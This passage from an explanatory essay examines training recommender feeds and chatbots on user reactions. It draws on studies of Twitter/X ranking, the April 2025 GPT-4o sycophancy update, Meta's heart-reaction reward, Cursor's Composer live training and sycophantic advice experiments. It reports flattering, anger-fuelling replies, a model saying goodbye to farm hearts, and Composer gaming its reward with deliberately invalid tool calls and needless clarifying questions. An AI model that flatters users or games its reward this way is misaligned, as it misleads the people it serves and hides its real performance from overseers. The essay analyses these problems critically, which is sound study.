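| How much readers wanted such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers felt angrier after seeing the tweets the algorithm chose, but also a little happier. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, reasoning that companies keep whichever ranking brings users back. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the ranking raised the company's measure of success while showing people political tweets they said they didn't want. Across all tweets, though, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

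The researchers also ranked tweets by stated preference, keeping the ten that each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had judged. These were less angry than the algorithm's choices. They were also less partisan, but mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, and might find civil ones from political opponents that people would welcome.

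In autumn 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 American X users about values such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's algorithm amplified correlated negatively with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and when the researchers repeated the study, the second correlation was slightly positive for Republicans.

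Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies matched them poorly. People who argue with posts they object to may therefore be training the algorithm to show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on personal engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people.

Popularity data also make it easy to mistake an effect for a cause. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) found in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* that the algorithm demoted tweets with no likes by about 88 per cent. They counted the likes weeks after the tweets were posted, so some may have had no likes because the algorithm had demoted them.

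It is less clear whether a feed has lasting effects on people. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on users' feelings about political opponents for up to three months. The study couldn't measure whether ranking by engagement encourages people to write angrier posts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Training a chatbot on users' reactions can change what it says, because it writes its own replies, while a feed can only choose among posts that people have written. OpenAI published two accounts of a case in which this went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April 2025 and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

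OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of the user.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy, which none of the launch tests measured. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' unease because users had responded well.

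OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After seeing this behaviour, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night. On Monday, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second, more careful account, it gave an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

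An invented example shows how harmless changes could add up in this way. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 4 points above a flattering one, while two new signals each score the flattering answer 3 points above the frank one. If OpenAI adds one new signal with 30 per cent of the weight, the frank answer still wins by 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.9 points. If it adds both, each with 30 per cent, the frank answer's lead becomes 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the flattering answer wins.

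OpenAI therefore knew what it had put in the update, what its tests had missed and how the released model behaved, but it was still guessing how much the thumbs data had contributed. Finding out would have required training the same model with and without that signal, and neither account reports such a comparison.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before launches and let personality problems block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in how it used feedback. That last change might not help people whose tastes the model has altered, like the news reader who came to enjoy outrage.

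The episode gives some support to Silver and Sutton's view that people can correct a bad reward when they see its effects. OpenAI reversed the update within days, partly because of users' feedback. But the model did not correct itself, and the early users' reactions had helped persuade OpenAI to release the update.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Meta compared models trained with different weights on users' reactions, a kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, called a "love" reaction, and do so for about one answer in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama language model on rewards for helpfulness and safety, adding the predicted hearts with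 a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 answers | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | 110 | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | 128 | 2.8% | −16% |

Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that training on hearts produced more hearts. The gain was 28 per cent at the higher weight. The smaller gain of 9.7 per cent is less certain. Its margin of error runs from about 1 to 19 extra hearts per 100,000 answers, and the true margin may be wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user may send dozens.

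The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as the average message to get one. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the version with the highest weight said goodbye each time. Replying this way was unlikely to earn hearts, so training had more likely produced a crude habit than a goal of collecting them. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

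The tone became more cheerful too, and the number of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals because users seldom reward a refusal. The version that gained the most hearts scored 16 per cent lower on helpfulness and also lower on safety, so the results don't support the claim in Han and colleagues' introduction that hearts rose by up to 28 per cent "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". They think the version with the smaller weight strikes a better balance.

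The researchers chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether people would come back. Among new users, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of answers marked with a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. They controlled for how many prompts each person had sent on the first day, but people who liked the chatbot immediately would probably give more hearts and be more likely to return. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a model trained to earn hearts will keep more of its users.

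### Coding assistants that learn from programmers

The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on programmers' reactions to the code it writes, such as whether they keep or delete it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects data from customers' use of the current model, converts their responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it, and releases the new version if it is no worse than the old one.

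Cursor reports that Composer 1.5's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These figures came from comparisons between versions in live use, but Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

A programmer who keeps an edit has usually had a chance to run it, so a kept edit is closer to Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards than a heart reaction is. But it reflects only what the programmer notices before Cursor gets the feedback, usually within an hour, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for much longer.

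Composer also learned two ways around its reward. One involved tool calls, the instructions the model issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Discarding examples of a behaviour protects it from the penalties that fall on the alternatives. Suppose the model makes an honest attempt at a hard task 95 times in 100 and a broken call the other 5. If penalties for failure halve the relative weight of honest attempts, the ratio becomes 47.5 to 5, and broken calls rise to about 10 in 100 even though they never earn a reward. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

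In the other case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less often and changed the reward. At Meta, training on heart reactions had made a model ask too few questions. In both products, the number of questions changed because of how the company scored the model, and had little to do with whether the user needed to be asked.

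Jackson and colleagues admit that live training increases the risk of such tricks, but argue that they are harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done, so each trick becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher score means a better model by definition. That is true, but the company can't tell from the score whether the reward does capture what users want. Cursor caught both tricks because they left visible traces. But the students in Wen's experiment approved nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs, and a company that learned from their approval would have received few bug reports.

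### Advice that people trust and return to

People have even less chance to test advice about a quarrel than to test a program. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average. In the 2026 version in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues report that, across the study's questions, the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did.

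In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions either as justified (the sycophantic version) or as unjustified. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. They also rated the answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted the model more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions.

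The participants did not recognise the flattery. They described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the critical model that way. The sycophantic model's responses were also less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider that person's point of view, which may be one reason people became less willing to make amends.

The experiment randomly assigned people to versions, so it can support a causal claim that an audit of a product can't. But the critical version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the difference may come from harsh criticism instead of flattery. An adviser who listened and then raised the other person's side might have been as popular as the flatterer. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later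 apologised, and nobody had independently judged who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels.

### Conversations that weaken a user's own judgement

Anthropic has looked for similar problems in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using software that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript seldom reveals what the person believed or did afterwards.

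Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The risk was higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some people had Claude write every message in a courtship, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, with instructions about when to send each one. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for basic decisions. In a few cases there was evidence of actual harm. For example, some people sent messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted them and said things like "it wasn't me".

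Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average, so a company that trained on these ratings could make such conversations more common. The ratings don't show that people liked being disempowered, because risky conversations are more common when the subject is relationships, and users may be more grateful for any help with a relationship than for help with a spreadsheet.

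A further test avoids that difficulty by comparing different answers to the same prompt. The researchers scored the answers with a preference model that its makers had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. The answer with more disempowerment potential sometimes scored higher, so training on better standards than a thumbs up had not reliably removed the problem.

In the feedback data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 around then, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to them. Different people may have started giving feedback, or users may have begun to trust AI more and confide in it more often.

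The evidence on emotional reliance has similar limits. OpenAI wrote in its second account that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not yet built its research on emotional reliance into its launch tests. Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300 conversations, but this rate measures who uses the chatbot, so it doesn't show how the chatbot affects them. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, accepts that researchers have measured emotional reliance among some heavy users, but treats wider harms inferred from companies' incentives as hypotheses.

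*Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites a finding that conversations tend to last longer when a chatbot endorses a user's delusions. The endorsement may keep people talking. But people with delusions may also talk for longer whatever the chatbot says, and a long conversation gives the chatbot more chances to agree.

### Why companies keep using reactions

Despite these faults, reaction data has advantages over other evidence. Han and colleagues point out that professional raters follow a company's guidelines and may not share users' priorities. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, so training on real customers avoids errors that a simulated user would introduce. The emotional-support experiment had this weakness, since one language model played every user.

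Reactions are also plentiful and up to date. Meta could gather 100,000 examples of answers that received hearts, even though people gave them to only one answer in 1,000. Cursor can respond to a change in its customers' work on the same day. It also hopes to adapt Composer to the habits of particular organisations, which Composer could not learn from a general set of raters.

A company can learn from users' reactions without making them the goal of training. OpenAI remarks that a thumbs down usually means something has gone wrong, and an engineer can investigate a cluster of complaints without rewarding a model for avoiding them. Meta's reward model closely predicted changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier models (r = 0.95), so Meta could use it to check a new model before release. Han and colleagues recommend using it this way only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy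 and safety, because its score mainly reflects a positive tone.

Companies can also combine users' reactions with surveys about what they want. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so platforms still rank mainly by engagement, and they earn more from advertising when people stay longer. But Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. They also cite an experiment on Twitter in which moving hostile political posts further down the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.
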